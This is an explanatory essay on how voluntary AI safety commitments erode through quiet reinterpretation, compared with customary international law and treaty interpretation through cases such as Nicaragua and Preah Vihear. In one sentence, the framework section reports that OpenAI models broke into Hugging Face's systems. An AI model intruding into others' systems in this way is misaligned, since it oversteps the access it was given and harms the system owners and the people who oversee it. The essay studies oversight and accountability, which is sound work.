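# How voluntary AI safety commitments erode through practice and reinterpretation

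## Voluntary AI safety commitments and what counts as erosion

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise about safety that no law required. AI companies and governments began making such promises in earnest in 2023, when almost no legislation covered the most capable AI models. Examples include testing a model for dangerous abilities before selling access to it, protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, and stopping work when safeguards are not ready.

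Some of these promises have weakened although nobody openly broke them. This is erosion, a gradual reduction in what a commitment requires in practice while the commitment or its name survives. It often happens through reinterpretation, in which a company or government keeps the words but changes what counts as meeting them. Both are hard for outsiders to see because the published document may look the same. Both are also easy to confuse with the more respectable practice of changing a bad promise in public and explaining why.

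How well a promise resists erosion depends largely on who wrote it, who may amend it, who decides what it means and what follows a breach. In an ordinary commercial contract, both parties write the terms and must agree to change them, a court settles disputes over their meaning, and the party in breach pays. Voluntary AI safety commitments, which take the form of company policies, joint pledges to governments or declarations by states, lack comparably firm rules on these points.

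### Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy saying which AI capabilities are dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. Twelve companies had one by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research organisation that first proposed the idea.

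Anthropic (2026) describes the core of its original policy as "if-then" commitments. The "if" is a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The "then" is the set of safeguards for that danger, in this case classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for weapons content), access controls, and better security for the model weights. The company tests its models to see whether they have reached the threshold. Many frameworks add a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight.

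OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before the company deploys it, while a model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not anyone plans to deploy it. The Critical threshold first mattered in practice in August 2026, when OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached it for cybersecurity. Other OpenAI models had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity.

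A company writes its voluntary safety framework alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is unusually explicit about who amends the framework, who interprets it and who checks compliance. The chief executive and the employee who runs the policy, called the "Responsible Scaling Officer", propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting a separate body of trustees. The same officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, the board gets a summary every quarter, and the company "may" tell the public about a serious case. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good. These are real controls, but most are internal to the company. State laws have begun to attach penalties to published frameworks,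 but the voluntary policy itself carries none.

### Joint pledges to governments

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. There were eight, and Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) reproduces them in full. The companies undertook to:

1. have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks and to self-replication;
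2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

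The commitments are limited in scope and duration. Where they mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then meant GPT-4 and its peers. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that a new system that only matched GPT-4's capabilities would not be covered. The red-teaming commitment applies to "major public releases". The companies intended all the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) repeated this clause for a second round that September.

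Ee and O'Brien (2023), in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noticed a larger gap in the commitments, which don't connect the results of red-teaming to the decision to release. A company could find something alarming, report it, release the model anyway and still have complied. The White House and the companies agreed on the wording together, but they set up no procedure for amending it and named nobody to interpret it. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that they also hadn't settled who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

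The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. The commitments closed the gap that Ee and O'Brien had found. Sixteen organisations initially agreed to them, including Zhipu.ai of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and four more joined later. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each signatory to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become "intolerable" unless mitigated, explain how the company would keep risk below them, and state what would happen if a model crossed one. "In the extreme", the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. They also promised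 to assign staff and resources to the work, to be open about how they were carrying it out, and to explain how outsiders took part, "if at all".

The Seoul text is firmer than the White House text about consequences but looser about almost everything those consequences depend on. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and may let its approach "evolve" if it publishes the change and its reasons. The text adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but it assigns nobody to make that assessment and sets no penalty.

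### Declarations by states

On the same day of the summit, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration. In its opening paragraph, they affirm a "common dedication to fostering international cooperation and dialogue" on AI (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Ministers then set themselves what the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) called an "ambition" to develop proposals for discussion before the French summit.

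Governments write such a declaration together, and in practice they amend it by issuing another one at a later meeting. Each state interprets it for itself. A state that breaches it faces embarrassment at most, and a breach would be hard to identify, since a government that keeps talking has arguably done what it promised. Declarations also become dated as the governments that signed them leave office. The official British page for the declaration's annex is now labelled as belonging to "the 2022 to 2024 Sunak Conservative government".

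### Four things that can happen to a promise

Companies can keep their voluntary commitments. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, although it had no firm evidence that the risk was high either. It interpreted its own commitment broadly, to its own disadvantage. Usually, though, the evidence that a commitment was kept comes from the company that made it. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), its account of how it had honoured earlier summit pledges, is a typical example.

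A company can also revise its commitment openly. When OpenAI issued the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it removed AI-driven persuasion from the risks the framework covers. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) disclosed the removal and listed the other OpenAI policies that would address persuasion.

A company can also disregard its commitment. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), an article from the watchdog group the Midas Project, Elon Musk's company xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft made up largely of placeholders and produced a fuller framework six months late. Another case is less clear because the companies may have been slow rather than unwilling. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to government testers before release, but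 three had not yet done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

The remaining possibility is reinterpretation, and it alone leaves no trace in the document and no missed date.

Each of these describes a single event, whereas erosion is a trend over time. A commitment can erode even through open revisions, if there are enough of them and each weakens it slightly while the document keeps the same title.

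### How to empty a promise without changing a word

Suppose a company promises to "test every model before release". The sentence is short and seems to leave no room for manoeuvre.

A commitment to "test" a model can stay in place while testers put less effort into bringing out what the model can do. In the first year, "test" might mean three weeks in which outside specialists, using the best prompting methods they know, try to get dangerous help out of the model. Two years later, it might mean an automated set of questions that runs overnight. METR found a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in only seven of the twelve frameworks. A commitment to test a model also doesn't imply that the model must pass.

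The term "model" is even vaguer. A company may take a system it has already tested, train it further, give it new tools and let it reason for longer. If the result counts as a new model, the commitment applies. If it counts as an improved version of the old one, the earlier test is enough, and a few such updates in a row can produce a system that no tester has examined. Gallagher reports that Google took roughly the second position in February 2026 about an upgraded reasoning mode, then added that it had run further safety evaluations.

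The word "release" might mean any use outside the laboratory, or only general sale to the public. On the narrow reading, a preview for selected customers is not a release, and neither is months of use inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment and assigns safeguards to each. This is a sensible use of the distinction, but a company whose commitment refers only to "release" could use the same distinction to exempt research and internal deployment.

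After these changes, the company runs automated tests overnight on some of its systems shortly before they go on general sale. It can still say, truthfully by its own definitions, that it tests every model before release, and nobody has lied. Each step also had a plausible reason, so an outsider who objects to any one of them will look pedantic. Automated tests are easy to repeat, nobody wants a three-week examination after every bug fix, and staff have to use a model to some extent to test it.

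The red-teaming clause in the White House commitments covers only "major public releases of new models within scope", which limits both the models and the releases it applies to. Those limits were in the public text from the start, so they are a weakness of the original commitment rather than erosion.

### Telling erosion from honest revision

Four questions help distinguish erosion from legitimate revision: whether the change was public, whether the developer gave reasons for it, whether something equally strong replaced what was lost, and whether the change came just as the commitment was about to constrain the developer's actions.

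Companies publicize changes to their commitments to different degrees. Anthropic (2026) keeps a page with the current and earlier versions of its policy. In May 2026 it listed eight versions, four of them with a marked-up comparison. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) notes that version 3.1, published in April 2026, was the only version of the framework to appear without a press release. The company recorded the change by adding a section to its post from September 2025. Readers had to know where to look, but the change still counts as public, unlike the one in the invented example, where the company published nothing.

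Stated reasons for changing a commitment are useful mainly because outsiders can check them later. Anyone who wants to weaken a commitment can easily find reasons, so a stated reason deserves little weight until somebody has examined it.

One way to judge whether a replacement commitment is weaker is to pick a situation that the old text covered and compare what the company would have had to do then with what it must do now. If the old duty was to stop and the new one is to publish an assessment, the replacement is weaker as a constraint, however informative the assessment is. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), reason this way about the risk reports that accompanied Anthropic's dropped pause commitment. They argue that a report that admits unacceptable risk and justifies deployment anyway will not cause the outcry that a broken pause would have.

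The timing of a change can raise suspicion, but it doesn't prove anything. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. The standard first took effect that same month. The company logged and explained the change, saying that weapons misuse was more likely to come from tricking the model than from stealing its weights, and that few employees could steal them anyway. But it did not replace the lost protection. The change does well on two of the four questions and badly on the other two, and someone who finds the argument about insiders convincing may still find the timing suspicious.

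OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 shows why the timing of a rewrite cannot settle whether it is erosion. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework now that models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds in it, most of which dated from 2023. The timing looks terrible, but OpenAI was also holding back training at the time and had added monitoring that, by its own estimate, used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Thresholds are only tested when a model reaches them, and their defects tend to come to light then too. Whether the rewrite is erosion depends on what the new text requires for the next Critical model.

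### The case for revisable promises

The first frameworks were based on guesses. In September 2023 language models were essentially chat programs, and nobody had a reliable way to measure whether one could help build a weapon, so Anthropic left its higher safety levels largely undefined. When its models did approach a threshold, it was still unclear from the measurements whether they could help build a weapon. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't confidently claim that the risk is low, but the results don't establish that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are released before the results are in.

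Holden Karnofsky makes the fullest argument for revision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He helped to devise these frameworks in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite of its own. He argues that a rigid promise can bias the tests it relies on. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would force a ruinous pause, everyone involved is under pressure to find that it has not. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure. If he is right, refusing to amend a commitment does not protect it from erosion, because the erosion moves from the wording to the test results, where it is harder to see. He adds that staff who think a rule unreasonable will follow only its letter, and that a company which waits until the last moment to change course teaches its rivals that promises are dropped once they become inconvenient. He thinks it should be "hard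 to change good policies for bad reasons", but not hard to change policies in general.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky accepts part of this criticism, conceding that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Williams and Freund think that, on balance, admitting constraints is better than keeping commitments nobody will follow in practice, but they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adopting the new disclosures.

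The argument from ignorance seems to justify changing a framework's thresholds and the tests for them, since those were guesses that better knowledge has replaced. It seems a much weaker reason to change what a company will do once it agrees that the danger is real. Karnofsky answers that the company had to learn about this too, because the safeguards that the highest levels seemed to call for, such as protecting weights against the most capable states, turned out to be beyond what any single company could achieve in the time available.

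## How the practice of states makes and changes unwritten law

International lawyers have long dealt with rules that change without anyone rewriting them, because many of their rules have no official text. Customary international law is unwritten law that binds states and arises from what they generally do and accept as law. It includes much of the law on the use of force and a state's immunity from lawsuits in another state's courts. To find out what a customary rule requires, a lawyer has to look at how states have behaved and what they have said about their behaviour.

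Although AI commitments are written, customary law offers a detailed account of how conduct can change what a rule requires. Companies differ from states, however, in ways that limit the comparison.

### Practice and belief

The United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), written by a body of legal experts, sets out the standard test. A customary rule exists if there is a general practice and states accept that practice as law. Lawyers call the second element opinio juris, the belief of states that a practice is legally required or permitted, not just convenient. Governments everywhere roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but this is only a habit, because none of them thinks the law requires it. The *Draft conclusions* describes a belief without a matching practice as "mere aspiration".

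The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be perfectly uniform or very old. It can include statements and deliberate inaction, but other states must know about it. Lawyers must then look separately for evidence that states believe the law requires or permits the conduct, because states do the same thing for many different reasons. The clearest evidence is an official statement of that belief. A considered statement by a senior minister usually carries more weight than a casual one by a junior official. Conduct that disadvantages a state is also better evidence than conduct that suits it.

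The International Court of Justice (1969) applied the test strictly in the North Sea Continental Shelf cases. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed between themselves and West Germany by equidistance, with every point on the boundary equally far from the nearest coast on either side. Germany's coast curves inward, so this would have left it with a small share. A 1958 convention prescribed equidistance for states that had not agreed otherwise, but Germany was not a party to it. Denmark and the Netherlands therefore had to argue that equidistance had become a customary rule.

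Denmark and the Netherlands pointed to some fifteen cases in which states had used the equidistance method. More than half of the states involved were, or soon became, parties to the convention, so they were presumably just applying it. The judges found "not a shred of evidence" that the others had thought the law required equidistance, and there were plenty of practical reasons to choose it. Almost all the lines ran between opposite coasts, where the method distorts less than between neighbours on the same coast. Even many more examples would not have been enough without evidence that states believed the law required the method. According to Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*, the judges rejected the Danish and Dutch argument by eleven votes to six.

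The judges also doubted that equidistance, as the convention framed it, could easily become a general rule. The convention ranked it below agreement between the neighbours, made an exception for "special circumstances" whose meaning was disputed, and let a state opt out of the provision when it joined. Customary rules apply to all states equally, and a state can't exempt itself at will. However, a state that objects clearly while a rule is forming, and keeps objecting, can escape it as a "persistent objector".

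Governments generally want the test for customary international law to stay demanding. The International Law Commission's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) collects their comments on a draft of its conclusions. The United States insisted on a "high threshold" and complained that parts of the draft went beyond existing law. New Zealand called the conclusions a useful practical guide with no normative character of their own.

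### Changing a rule by breaking it

If a customary rule consists of what states do and believe, it can change only when some states act differently. The first states to do so are often violating the existing rule, and at that point nobody can tell from their conduct alone whether it is a violation or the start of a new rule. The 2018 conclusions do not resolve this problem, as the United Nations commentary says they don't deal systematically with how rules "emerge, change, or terminate".

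The best-known court ruling on how state practice affects unwritten law came in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. In the early 1980s the United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and laid mines in Nicaraguan waters. An American reservation prevented the judges from applying the UN Charter directly, so they had to decide what customary law required, even though states had often used force and interfered in one another's affairs.

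In its 1986 judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a customary rule can survive a good deal of disobedience if states generally comply with it and generally treat departures as breaches. Under paragraph 186, a state that appears to break a rule but defends itself by "appealing to exceptions or justifications contained within the rule itself" confirms the rule, whether or not the defence is valid. Similarly, a driver who tells the police she was speeding to get someone to hospital accepts that the speed limit exists.

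The United States had defended itself in this way by claiming collective self-defence, meaning that it was helping El Salvador and other neighbours of Nicaragua against a Nicaraguan armed attack. American officials had at times also justified interventions by pointing to a country's ideology, weapons or foreign policy. The judges treated those remarks as political statements, because the United States had never claimed that such grounds gave it a legal right to intervene.

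A legal claim of that kind could have had a larger effect on the law. In paragraph 207 the judges accepted that a state's reliance on "a novel right or an unprecedented exception" might tend to modify a customary rule if other states shared the view in principle. A state's justification for its conduct can therefore affect the rule more than the conduct itself.

### How exceptions grow

Paragraph 186 keeps simple disobedience from weakening a rule, but it also suggests a good strategy for a government that wants more freedom, which is to affirm the rule and claim an exception. The claim confirms that the rule exists but leaves open how wide the exception is. If other governments don't object to a broad reading of the exception, the next government can start from that reading, and after enough rounds every state may still affirm a rule that no longer forbids much. The long argument over self-defence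 against imminent attack, which the Nicaragua judgment expressly left open, is about such an exception.

In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice examined the United States' claim that it was acting in collective self-defence. The court held that this required an armed attack, a declaration by the victim that it had been attacked, and a request for help. Supplying weapons to rebels in El Salvador would not have amounted to an armed attack by Nicaragua, and El Salvador had declared itself a victim only long after the American operations began. The United States had also never reported its actions to the UN Security Council, which the Charter requires of states acting in self-defence. Customary law did not require such a report, but the judges treated its absence as evidence of whether the United States believed its own argument.

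The wording of an exception also affects who can check its use. A 1956 treaty between the United States and Nicaragua allowed measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests. Judges at the International Court of Justice contrasted this with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a government take action that it "considers necessary" for its security. Because the 1956 treaty lacked the word "considers", the judges could decide whether the American measures were necessary. Most AI safety frameworks are closer to the trade agreement, since the company that wants to release a model also judges whether its safeguards are adequate.

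### Reading a treaty differently

Later conduct can also change what a written treaty requires. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Article 31(3)(b) also requires the interpreter to take account of later practice in applying the treaty "which establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation". An understanding that all the parties have come to share gets special weight because they made the treaty.

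The International Law Commission (2018), which also wrote the conclusions on custom, adopted separate conclusions on this kind of practice. Under these, the parties must share an understanding of the text, and know and accept that they share it. Silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. An interpreter may still consult a practice that only some of the parties follow, but it carries less authority.

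Practice can make a treaty stricter. The 1944 convention on civil aviation does not appear to require charter flights to get permission before landing on the way to their destination. States demanded permission for so long that they now generally accept that the convention requires it.

Practice can also loosen a treaty. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, medical vehicles "shall" display the red cross or another protective emblem. In Afghanistan, armed groups attacked marked vehicles, sometimes choosing them over other targets, so Germany and five of its allies covered the emblems. The Commission thinks such practice may confirm that the protocol leaves states some discretion in exceptional circumstances. It would be hard to call covering the emblems bad faith, since they exist to protect medical staff and were endangering them. But the practice has made the word "shall" a little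 weaker, and a government with a worse reason could try to use the same discretion.

Some departures from a treaty don't change its meaning. During its war with Russia in 1877 and 1878, the Ottoman Empire marked its ambulances with a red crescent, although the Geneva Convention of 1864 provided only for a red cross. The other parties accepted this for the duration of the war. The Commission regards their acceptance as a temporary exception that didn't change the meaning of the convention. The exception became permanent in 1929 through an open amendment, when states wrote the red crescent into a new convention after Turkey, Persia and Egypt had argued that other emblems were already in use and that nobody had objected.

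The Commission has struggled to distinguish interpreting a treaty from amending it. It originally proposed an article for the Vienna Convention under which practice could modify a treaty, but the states negotiating the convention deleted it by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. Many scholars believe that practice can modify a treaty anyway, while international courts have mostly avoided saying so. In 2018 the Commission settled on a presumption that states applying a treaty in a new way mean to interpret it, not amend it. It added that the possibility of amending a treaty through practice "has not been generally recognized".

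The presumption gives a treaty some protection against erosion, because a state cannot easily claim that years of lax practice have repealed an obligation. But it can also allow a large change to pass as an interpretation of the old text. The International Law Commission observes that courts and governments are reluctant to find that a treaty has been amended, and that this reluctance "goes hand in hand" with the wide freedom they give the parties to agree on an interpretation, sometimes beyond the ordinary meaning of the words.

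The voting rules of the UN Security Council are the standard example. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members for decisions on matters of substance. An abstention is not obviously a concurring vote, but the Council had long treated resolutions as valid when a permanent member abstained. After the Council declared South Africa's presence in Namibia illegal and requested a legal opinion on the matter, South Africa used the literal reading to argue that the request was invalid. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* (1971), usually called the Namibia opinion, because the Council's practice had been consistent and UN members had generally accepted it.

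Someone who knew only the Charter's text would get the voting rule wrong, but the judges did not say that practice had amended it. The Commission also warns against drawing a general rule from the opinion, because the Charter is the founding treaty of an organisation, and the organisation's own practice plays a special part in interpreting such treaties.

### Companies in the place of states

An AI company's practice is what it does when it tests its models, releases them, holds them back or adds safeguards. The reasons it gives in public are the counterpart of opinio juris. The match is loose, since a company that cites its safety framework is usually not expressing a belief about the law. For this comparison, the company need only accept that its commitment covers the case and determines what it has to do.

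Looking at conduct and reasons separately is useful even in this loose form. A company that delays a model may be obeying its framework, fixing a fault or waiting for more computing power, and outsiders see the same delay in each case. In a similar problem, the International Court of Justice relied in 1969 on a 1927 ruling that states' frequent restraint in bringing certain criminal prosecutions didn't show that they felt obliged to refrain. Prohibitions and pause commitments are especially hard to assess in this way, because following them often means that nothing happens.

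Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to switch on stricter safeguards against weapons misuse is relatively good evidence on both counts, because the company accepted a burden and explained the decision by referring to its framework.

In February 2026, Google treated its upgraded reasoning mode as an improved version of a model it had already tested. By the logic of paragraph 186, this position confirms the duty to test new models, but it also reduces the number of models that count as new. The further safety evaluations that Google reported may have made the release safer, but they do little to strengthen the commitment if Google also maintains that it wasn't required to run them. According to the United Nations commentary, a state's statements that no rule exists may likewise cancel the effect of its conduct that fits the rule.

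### Where the comparison fails

Companies do not make customary international law. The 2018 conclusions on custom count corporate conduct only as something states may react to. Even if all twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments tested their models the same way for a decade, they would not create a customary duty to test. Governments that endorsed or demanded such testing might eventually help create one. Comparing voluntary commitments to customary law can explain how a commitment loses its content, but it doesn't give anyone a legal claim against a company.

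A company can also rewrite its framework whenever it likes. This puts the frameworks even further from custom than the equidistance rule was, since the opt-out from that rule already counted against it in 1969. A company may still have reason to reinterpret its framework quietly instead of amending it, because a new version prompts people to compare it with the old one, whereas a new reading may go unnoticed. States often stretch a treaty because they cannot get the other parties to agree to an amendment. A company can't offer that excuse, since it needs no one else's agreement and could have published an amendment the same week.

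A more serious difference is that Article 31(3)(b) depends on agreement between the parties, but a company's framework has no counterparty. If the company's own conduct settled what the framework meant, the company could never breach it, because whatever it did would become the correct interpretation.

A state's silence can be treated as consent if a reaction was called for, which is known as acquiescence. To guard against this, the United States stated in its comments on the draft conclusions that its "failure to comment" on any part of the commentaries should not be taken as agreement. Employees, customers and watchdog groups can object to what an AI company does, but there is no settled rule about what their objections or silence would mean for its framework.

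Joint pledges such as the Seoul commitments fit the model somewhat better, because their signatories could share an understanding of the words. International law treats some unilateral public declarations by states as binding, but that doctrine was also made for states.

Voluntary commitments erode more easily than customary law in one respect, because they can be weakened in secret. A state's conduct cannot help change a customary rule if other states don't know about it. But a company that secretly shortens its tests immediately reduces the protection its promise gives the public, and outsiders don't know to object.

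### Lessons that survive

Paragraph 186 is useful even without a court, because anyone who claims an exception to a rule admits that the rule exists. If a company argues that an update is too small to count as a new model, it implies that some larger update would count. Outsiders can ask how large, and hold the company to its answer when the next update arrives. If the company can't describe any update that would count, its exception leaves no updates for the rule to cover.

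The presumption that new practice interprets a commitment should not extend to a company's own framework. It applies to states because all the parties to a treaty have an interest in its meaning and can resist a reading they dislike. A company that reinterprets its own promise usually faces no such resistance and often gains from the new reading. When its conduct conflicts with the ordinary meaning of its words, it is fairer to presume that the company has departed from its commitment until it changes the text and says so.

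The emphasis on conduct that requires sacrifice does apply to AI companies. A company that followed its framework while its models were far from any dangerous capability has shown little, because it gave up little to comply. OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to keep its largest planned training run on hold is better evidence of how it behaves under pressure than years of routine test reports. However, the decision is evidence about the framework only to the extent that the framework was the reason for it.

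Paragraph 207 also suggests watching whether other companies follow when one adopts a looser reading, because a novel exception begins to change a customary rule when other states share it. An AI company that reads the word "model" loosely at first weakens only its own promise, and its competitors can still embarrass it by testing more. Once they adopt the same reading, it begins to look like the industry's ordinary meaning of the word, and a company that still tests every update seems to be doing more than it promised.

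## When silence counts as consent and how objection prevents it

A looser reading of a rule spreads more easily when nobody objects to it, and usually nobody does. Under international law, judges may treat silence as acquiescence, but only under fairly strict conditions. Without those conditions, governments would constantly consent to things by accident, because they see far more of one another's conduct than they could ever comment on. But silence has to count sometimes, or a government could withhold an objection for decades and raise it when it became useful.

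### The conditions

Under conclusion 10(3) of the 2018 conclusions on custom, a state's failure to react to a practice over time can be evidence that it accepts the practice as law, provided that the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. To be in a position to react, the state must have known about the practice, or the practice must have been so public that it should have known, and it must have had the time and ability to respond. According to the United Nations commentary, circumstances usually call for a reaction when the practice harms the silent state's own interests or rights. The state may still offer another explanation for its silence.

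Azaria (2024), in *State Silence as Acceptance*, describes acquiescence as a presumption that lets a judge reach a decision without knowing what a silent government thought. She gives two reasons for presuming acceptance rather than opposition. First, acceptance is the more likely explanation, because governments are quick to protest when someone threatens their rights. Second, states need predictable relations, and unwritten law could hardly develop if every silent state had to be asked. These needs justify the presumption even though it will sometimes be wrong. A silent government may want to keep its options open, may not recognise the government making the claim, or may fear the economic cost of a quarrel.

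This reasoning suits powerful states better than weak ones. In 1950 the British international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht argued that states had a duty to protest against claims they disputed. Azaria criticises him for overlooking smaller states, which would inevitably stay silent most of the time. States have no such duty today, and some governments want to limit further when silence counts as consent. When the International Law Commission drafted its parallel rule on treaties, Britain proposed that silence should count only if circumstances "manifestly" called for a reaction, and the Czech Republic wanted to leave silence out of the rule altogether.

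### A map that nobody questioned

The temple of Preah Vihear stands on a promontory on the border between Cambodia and Thailand. In the early twentieth century, Cambodia was under French protection and Thailand was called Siam. A 1904 treaty set the border in this area along the watershed, the line between land that drains one way and land that drains the other. Siam lacked the means to map it and asked French officers to do so. In 1907 they completed eleven maps, one of which put the temple on the Cambodian side. Thailand later argued that the true watershed put it on the Thai side.

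The joint commission responsible for fixing the border had never approved the map, and the International Court of Justice (1962) accepted that it wasn't binding when the French produced it. It became binding because Siam responded without questioning the line. When the Siamese government received fifty sets of the maps in 1908, Prince Damrong, the interior minister, thanked the French minister in Bangkok and asked for fifteen more copies for provincial governors. The judges held that the circumstances "called for some reaction, within a reasonable period", and that Siam's failure to react amounted to acquiescence.

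Thailand had many later chances to object. After its own survey in 1934 and 1935, Thailand believed that the map departed from the watershed. Yet in 1937 it signed a treaty with France that confirmed the existing borders, and its survey department produced another map with the temple in Cambodia. In 1947 a commission met in Washington to hear Thai complaints about the frontier. Thailand complained about several other stretches but did not mention the temple.

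In the best-known episode, Prince Damrong, by then in charge of Siam's ancient monuments, visited the temple in 1930, and a French official received him with the French flag flying. Siam did not respond, although the judges thought it hard to imagine a clearer claim to the temple.

Thailand argued that only minor officials had seen the maps and that it had no need to complain because it already controlled the temple. Documents disproved the first claim. On the second, the judges answered that the acts of local administrators could not outweigh the consistent attitude of the central government. They also said that Thailand had benefited from a stable border for fifty years and could not now deny having agreed to it. They awarded the temple to Cambodia by nine votes to three.

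The legal scholar Victor Kattan calls the judgment controversial because it relied on an inaccurate sketch map and inferred Thai acquiescence from a photograph of the brief meeting in 1930. This understates the judges' reasoning. They found that Siam had already accepted the map by 1909 and treated most of what followed as confirmation. But Kattan has a point about the visit, since a guest's politeness at a reception is weak evidence of what his government believes about sovereignty.

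The judgment matters for written promises because the 1904 treaty's text put the border along the watershed. The judges concluded that both governments, without amending the treaty, had adopted an interpretation under which the map line prevailed wherever it differed from that clause.

### Sixty years of Norwegian decrees

Islands, rocks and deep inlets line the coast of Norway. Norway measured its coastal waters from straight lines drawn between the outermost islands and rocks, rather than from every bend in the shore, which reserved more of the sea for its own fishermen. It applied this method to parts of the coast in decrees of 1869 and 1889. Britain did not formally protest until July 1933. The International Court of Justice (1951) upheld the method by ten votes to two, partly because Britain had not contested it for more than sixty years.

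Britain replied that it hadn't known about the Norwegian system. The judges didn't accept this from a maritime power on the North Sea with large fishing interests. The French government had asked Norway to explain the 1869 decree almost as soon as it appeared. Norway had also refused to join an important fisheries convention in 1882, partly because it disputed the convention's maximum length for lines across bays, and Britain had tried to change Norway's mind. The judges held Britain to what an attentive government in its position would have known, whether or not anyone in London had read the decree.

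It is less obvious that the lines called for a British reaction from the beginning. The court's own summary, *Judgment of 18 December 1951* (1951), records that British fishermen had stayed away from the Norwegian coast for about 300 years until their trawlers returned in 1906. The lines therefore had little effect on British fishermen for more than half of the period of Britain's silence. The judges evidently thought that Britain's general interest in the freedom of the seas was enough to call for a reaction. That standard may be fair for a government with a navy and legal advisers, but it would be harsh for a small state.

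### Silence after claims of self-defence

Most governments say nothing in public when another state reports to the UN Security Council that it has used force in self-defence. *Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019), a study from Harvard Law School, examines the legal significance of that silence. It defines silence as the absence of any publicly detectable response, so a government that complained only in private, through its ambassador, would still count as silent.

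Lewis and colleagues compiled a catalogue of more than 400 self-defence reports, which their project page says runs from October 24, 1945 to the end of 2018. In their summary, *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law* (2019), they explain that the UN does not routinely tell its members when such a report arrives. Some governments may therefore have said nothing about a claim because they had never heard of it. Their silence would fail the first step of the test in conclusion 10(3).

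Legal scholars have nonetheless attached legal significance to silence, for example after Israel's 1976 raid on Entebbe airport in Uganda and after the international coalition began operations against Islamic State in Syria in 2014. They usually do so to argue for a wider right to use force. A government that has just used force has a strong reason to explain why it was lawful, while most others have no stake and some would rather not annoy it. Counting silent governments as supporters therefore tends to favour the one that used force.

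The study concludes that no amount of silence has a clear legal effect by itself. Lewis and colleagues propose a strong but rebuttable presumption that silence alone is not acceptance. This is compatible with Azaria's seemingly opposite presumption, because hers applies only after someone has shown that the silent state knew, could have reacted and had reason to. Lewis and colleagues want the UN to notify governments directly, so that their silence would at least be deliberate.

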